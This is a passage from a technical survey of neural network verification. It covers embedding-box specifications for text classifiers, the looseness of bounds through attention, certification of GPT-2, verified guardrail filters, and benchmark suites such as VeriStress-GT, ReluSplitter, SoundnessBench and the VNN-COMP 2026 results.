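A safeNLP counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that the classifier labels wrongly. It refutes the specification, but it doesn't show that any sentence would fool the classifier, because the point may lie in a part of the box that contains no sentence embeddings. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require particular behaviour on inputs that a network will never encounter. Ideally, a specification should cover only the inputs that occur in operation, known as the data manifold, but in most cases nobody has defined this manifold with mathematical precision.

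Proofs carry over to real text more easily than counterexamples do. If the classifier is right throughout a box, it gives the same label to every sentence whose embedding falls inside, including untested ones. The 418 proofs therefore apply to any real sentences in those boxes. The 662 counterexamples don't show how often the classifier fails on real text, and finding out would require a search for sentences that it mislabels.

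### Boxes small enough to prove and large enough to matter

A proof about a region is of little use if no new sentence falls inside it. Casadio and colleagues measured this by generating new variants of the original sentences and counting how many fell inside at least one region. They call this measure generalisability, and it is labelled coverage in the table. They used ERAN, an incomplete verifier, for the proofs.

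| Regions | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: coverage | Medical queries: proved | Medical queries: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube of radius 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube of radius 0.05 around each sentence | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around each sentence's variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

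The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost nothing except the sentences at their centres. Making the radius ten times as large multiplies the volume by 10³⁰, but verification then fails for most of the cubes.

Boxes around variants do better than the larger cubes in both respects. On medical queries, ERAN proved ten times as many of them at almost the same coverage. This is probably because such a box is wide only in the directions in which the wording changed. But the coverage test favours these boxes, since the new variants come from the same original sentences and mostly from the same kinds of change. So 48% coverage doesn't mean that the boxes contain 48% of the ways people would ask the question.

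Some of the proofs were missing because of the tool's limitations. Casadio and colleagues trained a second medical classifier to classify the worst-case points in its boxes correctly, then ran several verification tools on the same boxes. ERAN proved 57% of the properties, Marabou 82% and α,β-CROWN 88%. At least 31 percentage points of ERAN's shortfall therefore came from loose bounds on true properties.

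The result also depends on how the classifier is trained. Marabou proved only 62% of these properties for the original classifier. Adding the variants to the training data lowered the figure to 38%, so the classifier also needed to train on the worst points in each box.

Better tools and training increase the number of proofs, but coverage in the table depends only on the regions, whether or not any tool has verified them. In a later experiment with more varied rephrasings, Casadio and colleagues counted only the verified boxes. These contained 70.6% of the new medical variants and 21.7% of the new robot questions.

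### When the specification itself is wrong

A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. The language model Vicuna was asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of this rephrasing helps to define the box, the specification requires the classifier to mislabel the rephrasing, and a successful proof guarantees that it does.

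Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings of sentences from the robot-question data. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other 24%. For simple changes to letters and words, the figures were about 1% and 5%. The two often disagreed about which sentences had the wrong label, so even people may not agree on what the specification should require.

Casadio and colleagues removed rephrasings whose embeddings were too far from the original's. This made the boxes smaller, but on robot questions the share verified rose from 16% to 22% and coverage rose from 19% to 22%. Without the bad rephrasings, the boxes may have fit the intended meaning more closely.

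They also looked for verified boxes that contained sentences of the opposite class, and found at most 3 among 3,400 robot questions and none among 989 medical queries. They report a rate of 0.09% of all the boxes, but only about 740 were verified, and the rate among those is closer to 0.4%. These figures are minimums because the search covered only the sentences in the data and their variants.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

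In safeNLP, the transformer that computes the embedding is outside the specification. To verify a transformer itself, a tool has to bound its attention layers, in which each position in the text collects information from other positions. For position i, attention computes:

- a score for each position j: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d;
- a weight for each position: pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ);
- a weighted average: outputᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ.

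The query, key and value vectors q, k and v are linear functions of the layer's inputs, and d is the dimension of q and k. The middle step is softmax.

An attention score is computed from products in which both factors can vary. If the factors have ranges of width w₁ and w₂, any linear upper bound on their product is at least w₁w₂/4 too high at the centre of the ranges, so doubling both widths quadruples this minimum error. For widths of 0.2, it is 0.01. When d = 64, the score adds 64 such products and divides the sum by 8, so the minimum error is 0.08.

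Softmax adds a second source of error. Suppose two words have scores that can each be anywhere from −1 to 1. The first word's weight is then between 0.12 and 0.88. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator separately, even though the numerator is part of the denominator. Dividing the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator gives an upper limit of 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1.

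Even the exact limits for each weight aren't enough, because they leave out the requirement that the weights add up to 1. If both words have a value of 1, their weighted average must be 1, but the separate limits allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76.

A tool can avoid much of this error by bounding the whole average at once. If the values are fixed, raising a word's score increases the average when that word's value is above the average and decreases it when the value is below. The maximum therefore occurs with every score at one end of its range. After sorting the words by value, the tool only has to find where to switch from low scores to high ones. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tightens transformer verification by optimising softmax exactly. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports tighter intervals than earlier methods,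 especially in deeper networks.

In a real transformer, though, the values also vary, and they depend on the same inputs as the scores. Bounding the two separately discards this shared dependence.

#### Changing a single word

Changing one pixel leaves most of a convolutional network's first layer unchanged, but attention spreads a change much faster. Replacing a word changes the key and value at its position, which alter the attention scores, the weights and the weighted average at every position that attends to it.

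GPT-2, a language model from 2019, represents each token with 768 numbers, and each position attends to itself and earlier positions. If the specification lets only the first of 20 tokens vary, there are 768 free inputs, but after one attention layer all 15,360 numbers across the 20 positions can vary. From the second layer on, queries, keys and values may vary at every position, so the products in attention have two uncertain factors almost everywhere. If only the last token varied, only that position would be affected. Two specifications with the same number of free inputs can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

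### How far proofs about language models reach

A natural specification for text allows each word to be replaced by a synonym. With eight synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has about 10¹⁹ versions. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, cover all the versions by drawing a box around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms. They tested small models that classify film reviews. For those with ordinary training, they could not prove robustness to synonyms for any of the reviews, while attacks showed that at most about half were robust, so the true share could be anywhere in that range.

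Training with interval bounds made a large difference. One type of model trained this way reached 83.7% accuracy, and Xie and Alanwar proved that its answers were robust for about 75% of reviews. For 72% of reviews, the proof also held when any number of copies of another passage came before the review and words anywhere in the text could be replaced by synonyms.

Unlike transformers, these models read one word at a time and update a memory of fixed size. They multiply each part of the memory by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding new information. Intervals can follow that kind of update without the error compounding from word to word. The drawback of this robustness was that the models retained no detectable trace of a review if 4,096 neutral words came after it.

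For transformers, most results concern robustness within a small radius around the embeddings. Casadio and colleagues list deterministic methods from 2020 and 2021 that handled transformers with about a million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles a much larger model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, for the property that the model's top choice for the next token stays the same. Tracking how the perturbation affects the scores of all 50,257 tokens would take too much computation, so the method builds its bounds on a smaller selection of scores.

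At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 text samples. It estimates part of the error from 20 samples and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor of 2, so the certificates aren't strict proofs. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54%, but that factor had produced some false certificates. Checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no false certificates with a factor of 2.

Attention is probably one reason strict proofs for GPT-2 are so hard to obtain, as with the tiny vision transformers, and the number of inputs that vary may be another. Size alone can't explain the difficulty, since GPT-2 has fewer parameters than VGGNet16.

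Network size is still a practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard tools need to fit the network's weights and the coefficients of its relaxation in a single graphics processor's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide both among several processors, which allows larger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds.

The GPT-2 result also has limited meaning for text. The region within a radius of 0.002 probably contains no other token's embedding, the same problem as with the smallest cubes around sentences. The property also concerns the choice of only one token, while a reply of 100 tokens takes 100 such choices, each of which becomes part of the input for the next.

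Randomised smoothing can be applied to larger models, but it offers a weaker guarantee. It runs the model on thousands of randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. A statistical test then shows, with a stated chance of error, that this answer would stay the same if the input changed slightly. Casadio and colleagues list applications to transformers with 100 million to a billion parameters, with error rates between 0.1% and 5%. The guarantee covers only the most common answer across the copies, so the model's answer to a single input may still change.

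### "Gives no harmful advice"

All the properties in this section so far require an answer to stay the same. Chatbot users usually want other things, such as harmless advice, true statements, or summaries faithful to their source. Harmlessness, truth, and faithfulness have no accepted formal statement.

Verifying that a language model "gives no harmful advice" would require a condition on the output that separates harmful replies from harmless ones. No list of words does this, because the same reply can help one user and injure another. For example, whether it is safe to take painkillers with a glass of wine depends on the drug, the dose and the person. A rule such as "never prints this telephone number" is easy to state, but a short program can enforce it by checking each reply, without any proof about the network.

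Some researchers see this as a basic limit on formal guarantees. Casadio and colleagues argue that no one can compute similarity of meaning in general, so no embedding can be perfect. They also doubt that verifiers will ever catch up with the growth of language models. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) observe that harmful behaviour has no natural specification over text, and that a small radius around a prompt has no particular meaning. On this view, a verifier can only prove a substitute for the property people care about.

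One reply is to choose a better substitute. Kezins and colleagues study guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content on behalf of a larger model. They define the specification over the numbers the classifier computes just before an activation function, as a convex region around its representations of harmful text. A verifier can then check the classifier's behaviour over the whole region. This gives "harmful" a precise meaning, but that meaning depends on the examples used to draw the region and on how the classifier represents them, and new kinds of harmful text may fall outside the region.

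Casadio and colleagues propose placing a small verified filter in front of the chatbot. If the filter recognises a medical query, it sends the query to a simple rule-based system instead of the chatbot. The verifier then only has to check which queries reach the chatbot, rather than a property of all possible advice that nobody can state. Mistakes in one direction are tolerable, since sending a harmless question to the rule-based system is only a nuisance.

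The filters also worked better in tests than instructing a chatbot. Casadio and colleagues told the chatbot Vicuna to give a fixed reply to every medical query or question about its identity. On F1, a score that penalises both missed queries and false alarms, Vicuna reached 55% on identity questions and 64% on medical queries, while the trained classifiers scored between 75% and 95%. Vicuna dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do much better, though a test score can't guarantee its behaviour.

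The guarantee from a verified filter covers only sentences whose embeddings fall inside its verified boxes. For these sentences, the system could reach the same result without a proof, by checking the embedding against the 30 pairs of limits and sending anything inside a box to the rule-based system. Casadio and colleagues mention using the boxes alone as one option, but prefer to combine them with the classifier, which can also catch queries outside the boxes. The system depends on the classifier only for those outside queries, which the proofs do not cover.

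## Test instances built with adjustable difficulty

Benchmarks from real applications can show that one specification takes longer to verify than another, but rarely why. For example, letting more pixels of an image vary can change the number of free inputs, the number of unstable neurons and the margin all at once. When Kaulen widened his image classifiers, they had different weights after training, so their margins changed too. Timeouts are also hard to interpret, because an unsolved property may be true and hard to prove, or false and hard to refute.

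Researchers can avoid these problems by designing the network and the specification together. They then know the answer in advance, as with the formulas in SAT ReLU, and have more control over what makes the instance hard. Troxell and colleagues built VeriStress-GT this way. Its nine constructions produce robustness properties known to be true, and each has settings that make the properties harder to verify. They generated 225 instances. For 22 of these, they searched numerically for counterexamples instead of proving that the property holds. They gave each of five verifiers up to 600 seconds per instance on a server with 32 processor cores. The paper mentions no graphics processor, so α,β-CROWN may have been slower than at the competition.

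### A network that is constant on the region

Suppose an input can vary between 0.4 and 0.6. The function

2 + ReLU(0.4 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

equals 2 throughout that range, because both ReLUs output zero, and it changes only outside the range. Troxell and colleagues apply functions like this to the network's 100 inputs and pass the results to a second network. The second network receives the same numbers for every permitted input, so its output can't change, however many layers it has. If the correct class wins at that one point, the whole network is robust.

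Verifiers can exploit this too. Interval arithmetic gives the exact value 2, so every neuron in the second network has a fixed input and none is unstable. The second network had 1 to 50 layers in the five instances tested. α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and PyRAT solved all five in 4 to 6 seconds on average, while nnenum doesn't support this type of network. A useful classifier's output would depend on its input, but the result shows that extra layers add little difficulty if the perturbation never reaches them.

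### Neurons that are never both inactive

Another construction uses pairs of neurons whose inputs are

z₁ = w·(x − x₀) + γ and z₂ = −w·(x − x₀) + γ,

where x₀ is the original input and γ is a positive number. The two always add up to 2γ, so at least one of them is γ or more. With a single input, x₀ = 0, w = 1, γ = 0.1 and a radius of 1, they are x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1, and each ranges from −0.9 to 1.1. Both neurons are unstable, but the larger of their outputs never falls below 0.1. A tool that bounds them separately has to allow for both being zero, which no x can cause.

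The network takes the larger output of each pair and uses the smallest of these values as the score of the correct class. All other classes score zero, so the margin is at least γ.

For a single pair, linear bounds with well-chosen slopes can prove this, because the larger of two numbers is at least their average, and the average of x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1 is 0.1. Taking the minimum over several pairs makes the proof harder. If r₁ and r₂ are the values for two pairs that depend on different inputs, the network can compute their minimum as r₁ − ReLU(r₁ − r₂). In the example, r₁ − r₂ ranges from −1 to 1, and replacing the ReLU with its linear upper bound gives a lower bound of (r₁ + r₂)/2 − 0.5 on the minimum. This can be as low as −0.4, although the true minimum is 0.1, so the tool has to split. The test instances have up to 128 pairs.

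PyRAT solved all 14 instances, taking 21 seconds on average, and α,β-CROWN solved 13. NeuralSAT solved only 6 and Marabou only 2. The construction is therefore hard only for some methods.

### Results on all nine constructions

The other constructions target different weaknesses. In the contracting networks, each layer multiplies the largest possible change by a factor below 1, so the perturbation shrinks with depth. The shared-input networks average many copies of the difference that h computes. In the corner networks, the score of each wrong class is a convex function, which reaches its maximum over the box at a corner. For the exact-radius instances, a mixed-integer solver finds the critical radius, and the specification uses a radius between 50% and 99.99% of that value. Two constructions use attention, and one uses polynomials.

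The table gives the number of properties each tool proved. A dash means the tool doesn't support the network or returned an error.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant on the region | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contracting | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired neurons | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Shared-input neurons | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
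| Corners | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |

Every tool solved all the contracting networks, though the average time ranged from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 for NeuralSAT. No tool was best on every construction. NeuralSAT did much worse than PyRAT on paired neurons but solved the most exact-radius instances.

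The perfect scores on attention contrast with the competition, where α,β-CROWN left many vision-transformer instances unsolved. The way Troxell and colleagues prove robustness may explain the difference. For softmax attention, they calculate a conservative upper bound on how far the output can move and require the margin to exceed it. The output may actually move much less than that, in which case a verifier could prove robustness even with loose bounds. The constructed networks are also small, with at most 32 positions.

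### Changing one setting at a time

The polynomial construction most clearly separates the effect of size from other causes of difficulty. Its networks have one hidden layer, where each neuron raises its input to a fixed power instead of applying a ReLU. To create an instance, Troxell and colleagues find a point on the boundary between two classes and shift each of its input values by 0.02 to get the centre of the region. The region's radius is 0.02 − δ, so the boundary point lies outside it at a distance of δ.

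The experiments started with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, power 10 and δ = 0.005, then varied one setting at a time. For each value, α,β-CROWN ran on five instances, with a limit of 300 seconds.

| Setting | Values tested | Timeouts out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 50 to 300 | none |
| Hidden neurons | 50 to 500 | none |
| Power | 2 to 16 | none |
| | 18, 20, 22 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Distance δ | 0.005, 0.001, 0.0001 | 0, 1, 4 |

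Having six times as many inputs or ten times as many neurons barely changed the average time, which stayed between 6 and 9 seconds. Higher powers and smaller distances caused timeouts. With only five instances per value, the exact counts mean little, but the contrast is clear.

Because δ and the radius must add up to 0.02, reducing δ from 0.005 to 0.0001 also widens the region by about a third in every direction. Some of the added difficulty may come from the wider region rather than the smaller distance to the boundary.

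### Five measures of difficulty

Troxell and colleagues also propose a Difficulty Profile, a set of five numbers that anyone can calculate for an instance without running a verifier. They take sample points xᵢ from the region and use μ(x), the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival. The five numbers are:

- **Sampled margin:** M = the smallest μ(xᵢ). A small value means the property is close to failing.
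- **Interval gap:** G = (M − L)/(|M| + η), where L is the lower bound on μ from interval arithmetic and η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A large value means the interval bounds are loose compared with the margin.
- **Unstable fraction:** U = the number of unstable neurons divided by the total. For smooth activation functions, a neuron counts as unstable if its slope varies by more than a set amount.
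- **Variety of local behaviour:** A = log(the number of different gradients of μ among the samples). Before counting, they divide the gradients by the largest gradient size in the region and round them to a grid. For a ReLU network, a large value means the samples fall on many linear pieces with different slopes.
- **Effective gradient dimension:** d = the average of (Σⱼ|gⱼ|)²/(Σⱼgⱼ² + η), where g is the gradient of μ at a sample. A gradient of (3, 0, 0) gives 1 and a gradient of (1, 1, 1) gives 3, so a large value means the margin is sensitive to many inputs.

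The small network h from the first section shows how these numbers behave. Ignoring η and assuming evenly spread samples, they are:

| | h ≤ 1.2 on [−1, 1] | h ≤ 1.05 on [−1, 1] | h ≤ 1.2 on [0.6, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled margin M | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Interval gap G | 2.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Unstable fraction U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variety A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Gradient dimension d | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

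Changing only the threshold leaves the last three numbers the same. The interval gap quadruples because its formula divides by the margin, even though the interval bound on h is no looser. The two measures therefore overlap.

When the sampled margin is positive, interval arithmetic can prove the property only if G is below 1. In the last column G is 2, but both neurons are stable, so linear bounds prove the property in one pass. G can therefore overstate the difficulty for tools that use tighter bounds than interval arithmetic.

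#### What the profile shows about timeouts

The profile can separate features that usually occur together. In the corner networks, all the samples have the same rounded gradient, so A is zero and d is close to zero, but verifiers still slow down or time out as the interval gap grows. This suggests that loose bounds alone can make a property hard. The paired neurons combine a large gap with many unstable neurons and a large gradient dimension.

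Troxell and colleagues calculated the same numbers for two older image benchmarks. In one, based on handwritten digits, the last 16 of the 90 instances have interval gaps above 200,000, far higher than the rest. In the other, seven consecutive instances have gradient dimensions above 1,000, and at most two of the five tools could prove any one of them. The type of image may partly explain the second result, since the gradient dimension can't exceed the number of inputs and the digit images have only 784 pixels.

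Across all the benchmarks, the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the gradient dimension was small. This makes sense if the margin depends on only a few inputs, because splitting those inputs can quickly determine whether the property holds, even if many neurons are unstable.

Troxell and colleagues also tested the numbers of parameters, layers and nonlinear neurons as possible measures. They left all three out, noting that the parameter count does not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones.

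The profile is a diagnostic aid and can't be used to calculate running time. It covers only robustness properties, and Troxell and colleagues ran few repetitions with different random seeds. The sampled margin can also be much too high, because the samples may miss a narrow part of the region where the network nearly fails or fails.

### The same function with more unstable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues found that networks with more unstable neurons tend to take longer to verify, but those networks also computed different functions. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* introduces ReluSplitter, Li and Nguyen's tool for adding unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes.

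It relies on the fact that ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v for every number v. Li and Nguyen give an example with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) has an input between 3 and 7, so it is always active. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three others:

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)
- b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)
- output = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

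When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, for example, a is 0, b is 1.5 and the output is 3, the same as before. But a's input ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and b's from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. Previously, a verifier could pass on x₁ + x₂ + 1 exactly. Now, if it uses linear bounds, an upper bound with the same slope is about 0.94 too high.

Adding neurons also makes the network larger, so Li and Nguyen built a control version of each network. The control has as many neurons and layers as the ReluSplitter version, but its added neurons are stable. Li and Nguyen started with instances that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes and allowed three times as long for the modified versions. In the table, 1 means verification took as long as it did originally, and 2 means it took twice as long.

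| Networks | Tool | Control: average | ReluSplitter: average | ReluSplitter: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| Digits, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
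| Colour photographs, convolutional | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| Colour photographs, residual | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

On the digit networks, the extra size alone changed the average time by less than 60%, while the extra unstable neurons made verification 6 to 13 times slower on average. The medians are much lower because many of the original instances were trivial, and most of their running time went to loading the software. A few instances account for much of the average. α,β-CROWN took about 150 times as long on one digit instance as it did on the original.

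The time limit hides some of the effect. Li and Nguyen reran 55 modified photograph instances that had timed out, this time with a 20-minute limit, and only seven were solved.

α,β-CROWN was no slower on the modified ACAS Xu networks. It probably splits on inputs for these networks, so it doesn't need to settle the added neurons one by one. The result also fits the pattern in VeriStress-GT, because a network with five inputs can't have a gradient dimension above 5.

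Size and structure did matter in one case, the residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. There, α,β-CROWN took four times as long on average on the control version, and it timed out on some control instances even though it solved both the original and the ReluSplitter version. The median time barely changed, so the slowdown affected only a few instances.

The choice of where to split also affects the results. Li and Nguyen note that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute bounds with the same software library but choose splits differently. NeuralSAT timed out on many of the modified convolutional instances that α,β-CROWN solved. The same difference may help explain why NeuralSAT solved fewer of the paired-neuron instances in VeriStress-GT.

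ReluSplitter can make verification take many times as long without changing the specification, the margin or any output of the network. Difficulty therefore depends on how the network represents the function, as well as on the function and the specification.

### Known answers reveal wrong ones

The VeriStress-GT properties are true, so any counterexample a tool reports is an error. Marabou reported five, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, since several tools failed when the radius was 99.9% of the critical radius.

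They also generated exact-radius instances with a radius slightly beyond the critical one, which makes the property false. These exposed a more serious bug in a verifier that they don't name. It checked every rival class but returned only the result for the last one, so it could report a network as robust even when an earlier class could outscore the correct one. The developers have since fixed the bug.

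False properties like these test a verifier's proofs only if its initial attack misses the counterexamples. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks so that attacks would miss them. They were responding to a case from the 2023 competition, in which Marabou reported verifying every instance in a vision-transformer benchmark. No tool had found a counterexample to any of the instances, but the organisers later traced Marabou's result to a problem with an external solver.

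To hide a counterexample, the SoundnessBench developers choose a random point inside the region and a wrong class for it. They then train the network with two goals that pull against each other:

- The network should give the chosen point the wrong label, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the point easier for attacks to find.
- The network should give the right label to every perturbed input that an attack finds during training.

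At first, training on each new set of attacks undid what the network had learned from earlier ones, so the developers kept the attacks from several recent rounds and trained on them together. After training, they removed any instance where a stronger attack found a counterexample or where the chosen point no longer had the wrong label. They also included ordinary instances, so that nobody could do well by assuming every property was false.

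The resulting 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples, which revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The sampled margin in a Difficulty Profile would probably be positive for these instances, since random samples are even less likely than an attack to find a hidden counterexample.

### Verifying the code instead of the model

Most neural network verifiers treat a network as a mathematical function with exact arithmetic, but the program that runs it rounds its results, so a property that holds for the function can fail for the program. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, increasing the input from 15 by about three millionths lowers the output from 0.9375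 to 0.93749994.

General software verifiers can account for rounding because they analyse the program itself. To test them on neural networks, Manino and colleagues created NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs with known answers. The programs range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and include a version of SAT ReLU. For some of the simpler functions, the researchers found the answer by brute force.

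On average, eight leading software verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and the wrong answer for 3%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some programs call standard mathematical functions whose exact behaviour depends on the software library, but supplying the code for those functions helped only slightly.

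These tools analyse every arithmetic operation, including its rounding, and how the program uses memory, so the same network can be much harder to verify as a program than as a mathematical function. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of NeuroCodeBench came out, so part of the problem may have been a lack of suitable tests.

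## How the benchmarks and the tools compare

Comparing benchmarks from different fields can show how well a network's size predicts how hard the network is to verify. The table below covers 13 benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2026, ordered by the size of their largest network, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. Each percentage is the share of instances that a tool solved, by proof or counterexample. α,β-CROWN won the competition, PyRAT came third, and SuperSimple is the baseline that never splits.

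| Benchmark | Parameters | Free inputs | Property | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | stability of a drone | 100% | 10% | – |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | one label throughout an embedding box | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | collision-avoidance advice | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| SAT ReLU | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | a formula is never true | 100% | 89% | 65% |
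| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | robustness | 62% | 35% | – |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | output stays near a linear function | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| ml4acopf | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | power-grid limits | 99% | 58% | 25% |
| MalBeWare | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | malware classification | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | robustness, binarised networks | 80% | 2% | – |
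| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | robustness, 100 classes | 80% | 60% | 17% |
| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | error limits and monotonicity | 100% | 84% | 13% |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | output above or below a number | 100% | 100% | – |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | robustness | 100% | 83% | – |

(A dash means that the published results leave the tool out, as they do when it times out on every instance. On SAT ReLU, SuperSimple also gave 14 wrong answers.)

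### Size, free inputs and gaps between tools

α,β-CROWN solved every instance for both the smallest network and the largest. Its worst result was on the vision transformers, which have only about 70,000 parameters. PyRAT solved 10% of the instances for the smallest network but all of those for lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters.

PyRAT's results are more useful for measuring difficulty than those of the winner, α,β-CROWN, because α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 main-track benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list usable network sizes for 22 of the 24. Across these 22, the rank correlation between the size of the largest network and the share of instances PyRAT solved is about −0.05, so size barely predicts that share.

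The number of free inputs is a better guide. PyRAT tended to solve a smaller share when more inputs could vary (rank correlation about −0.5). The winner, α,β-CROWN, fits the same pattern, since 207 of the 209 main-track instances it left unsolved, out of 3,373, come from benchmarks that involve images. LSNC-ReLU is the clearest exception, because it has only six free inputs and PyRAT solved almost none of it.

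VGGNet16 is both large and hard to verify, and only four tools solved any of its instances. LSNC-ReLU was just as hard by that measure, even though its network is very small.

The widest gaps in the table between α,β-CROWN and PyRAT are on LSNC-ReLU (90 percentage points), traffic signs (78) and ml4acopf (41). α,β-CROWN has techniques designed for two of these benchmarks' difficulties, with clipping for the stability properties in LSNC-ReLU and GenBaB for the curved functions in ml4acopf. On traffic signs, the gap comes entirely from counterexamples, since no tool proved any of the properties. A wide gap suggests that a property needs a particular technique, but a general tool can include that technique. Vibecheck, the runner-up, solved all of LSNC-ReLU and 96% of ml4acopf.

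SuperSimple's results show roughly how often a gradient attack and one round of linear bounds are enough. On MalBeWare, it proved 120 of the 121 true properties and found all 29 counterexamples, so good tools can hardly differ on that benchmark. It solved 76% of safeNLP, which is less impressive because 61% of those properties are false. It found every counterexample but proved only 39% of the true properties. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so its lack of splitting may not explain all of its timeouts.

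### How the choice of instances affects the scores

The percentages apply only to the instances that a benchmark's designers kept. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, the designers removed images that a plain CROWN-like method could verify, so the scores on these three benchmarks cover only the harder images.

The choice of instances can greatly affect how many a tool fails to solve, as Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark of certified image classifiers shows. α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of his 60,000 original instances. He chose 60 of them for the competition, deliberately including many that were slow or had timed out, and α,β-CROWN left 37% of those unsolved under somewhat shorter time limits.

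Filtering could also exaggerate the effect of free inputs, since the three filtered benchmarks all have thousands of them. Without those three, the correlation weakens only slightly, from about −0.5 to −0.45.

Time limits vary widely too. The limit per instance was 20 seconds for safeNLP and averaged 20 minutes for VGGNet16. LinearizeNN had 15 hours in total, though the rules allow only six, so the perfect scores on it were achieved under a generous time limit.

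Some developers also tune their tools to the benchmarks. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different sequence of methods for each benchmark. A high score may therefore depend on settings that an ordinary user wouldn't know to choose. NeuralSAT's developers, however, say their tool needs no tuning.

A tool gets no points for a benchmark it doesn't enter, so the overall ranking is a poor guide for anyone with one kind of problem. Bright, from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks. It finished seventh overall, although it scored 1,000.5 points on those 11, compared with 995.4 for PyRAT.

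Tool developers propose many of the benchmarks themselves. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 on the main track. PyRAT averaged 54 points out of 100 on those seven and 84 on the others. Proposing benchmarks may give developers an advantage, though not necessarily an unfair one, since they naturally propose the problems they are working on. Yet α,β-CROWN missed the top score on only three benchmarks, all of them proposals from its own team.

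Designers often simplify a network before verification. The object detector and the vision transformers are much smaller than the usual models, and a small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations of motion. The transformers also use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so it needs no relaxation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so the verifier would have to bound another nonlinear function. A score of 62% on the simplified transformers is therefore weak evidence of how verifiers would perform on full-sized ones.

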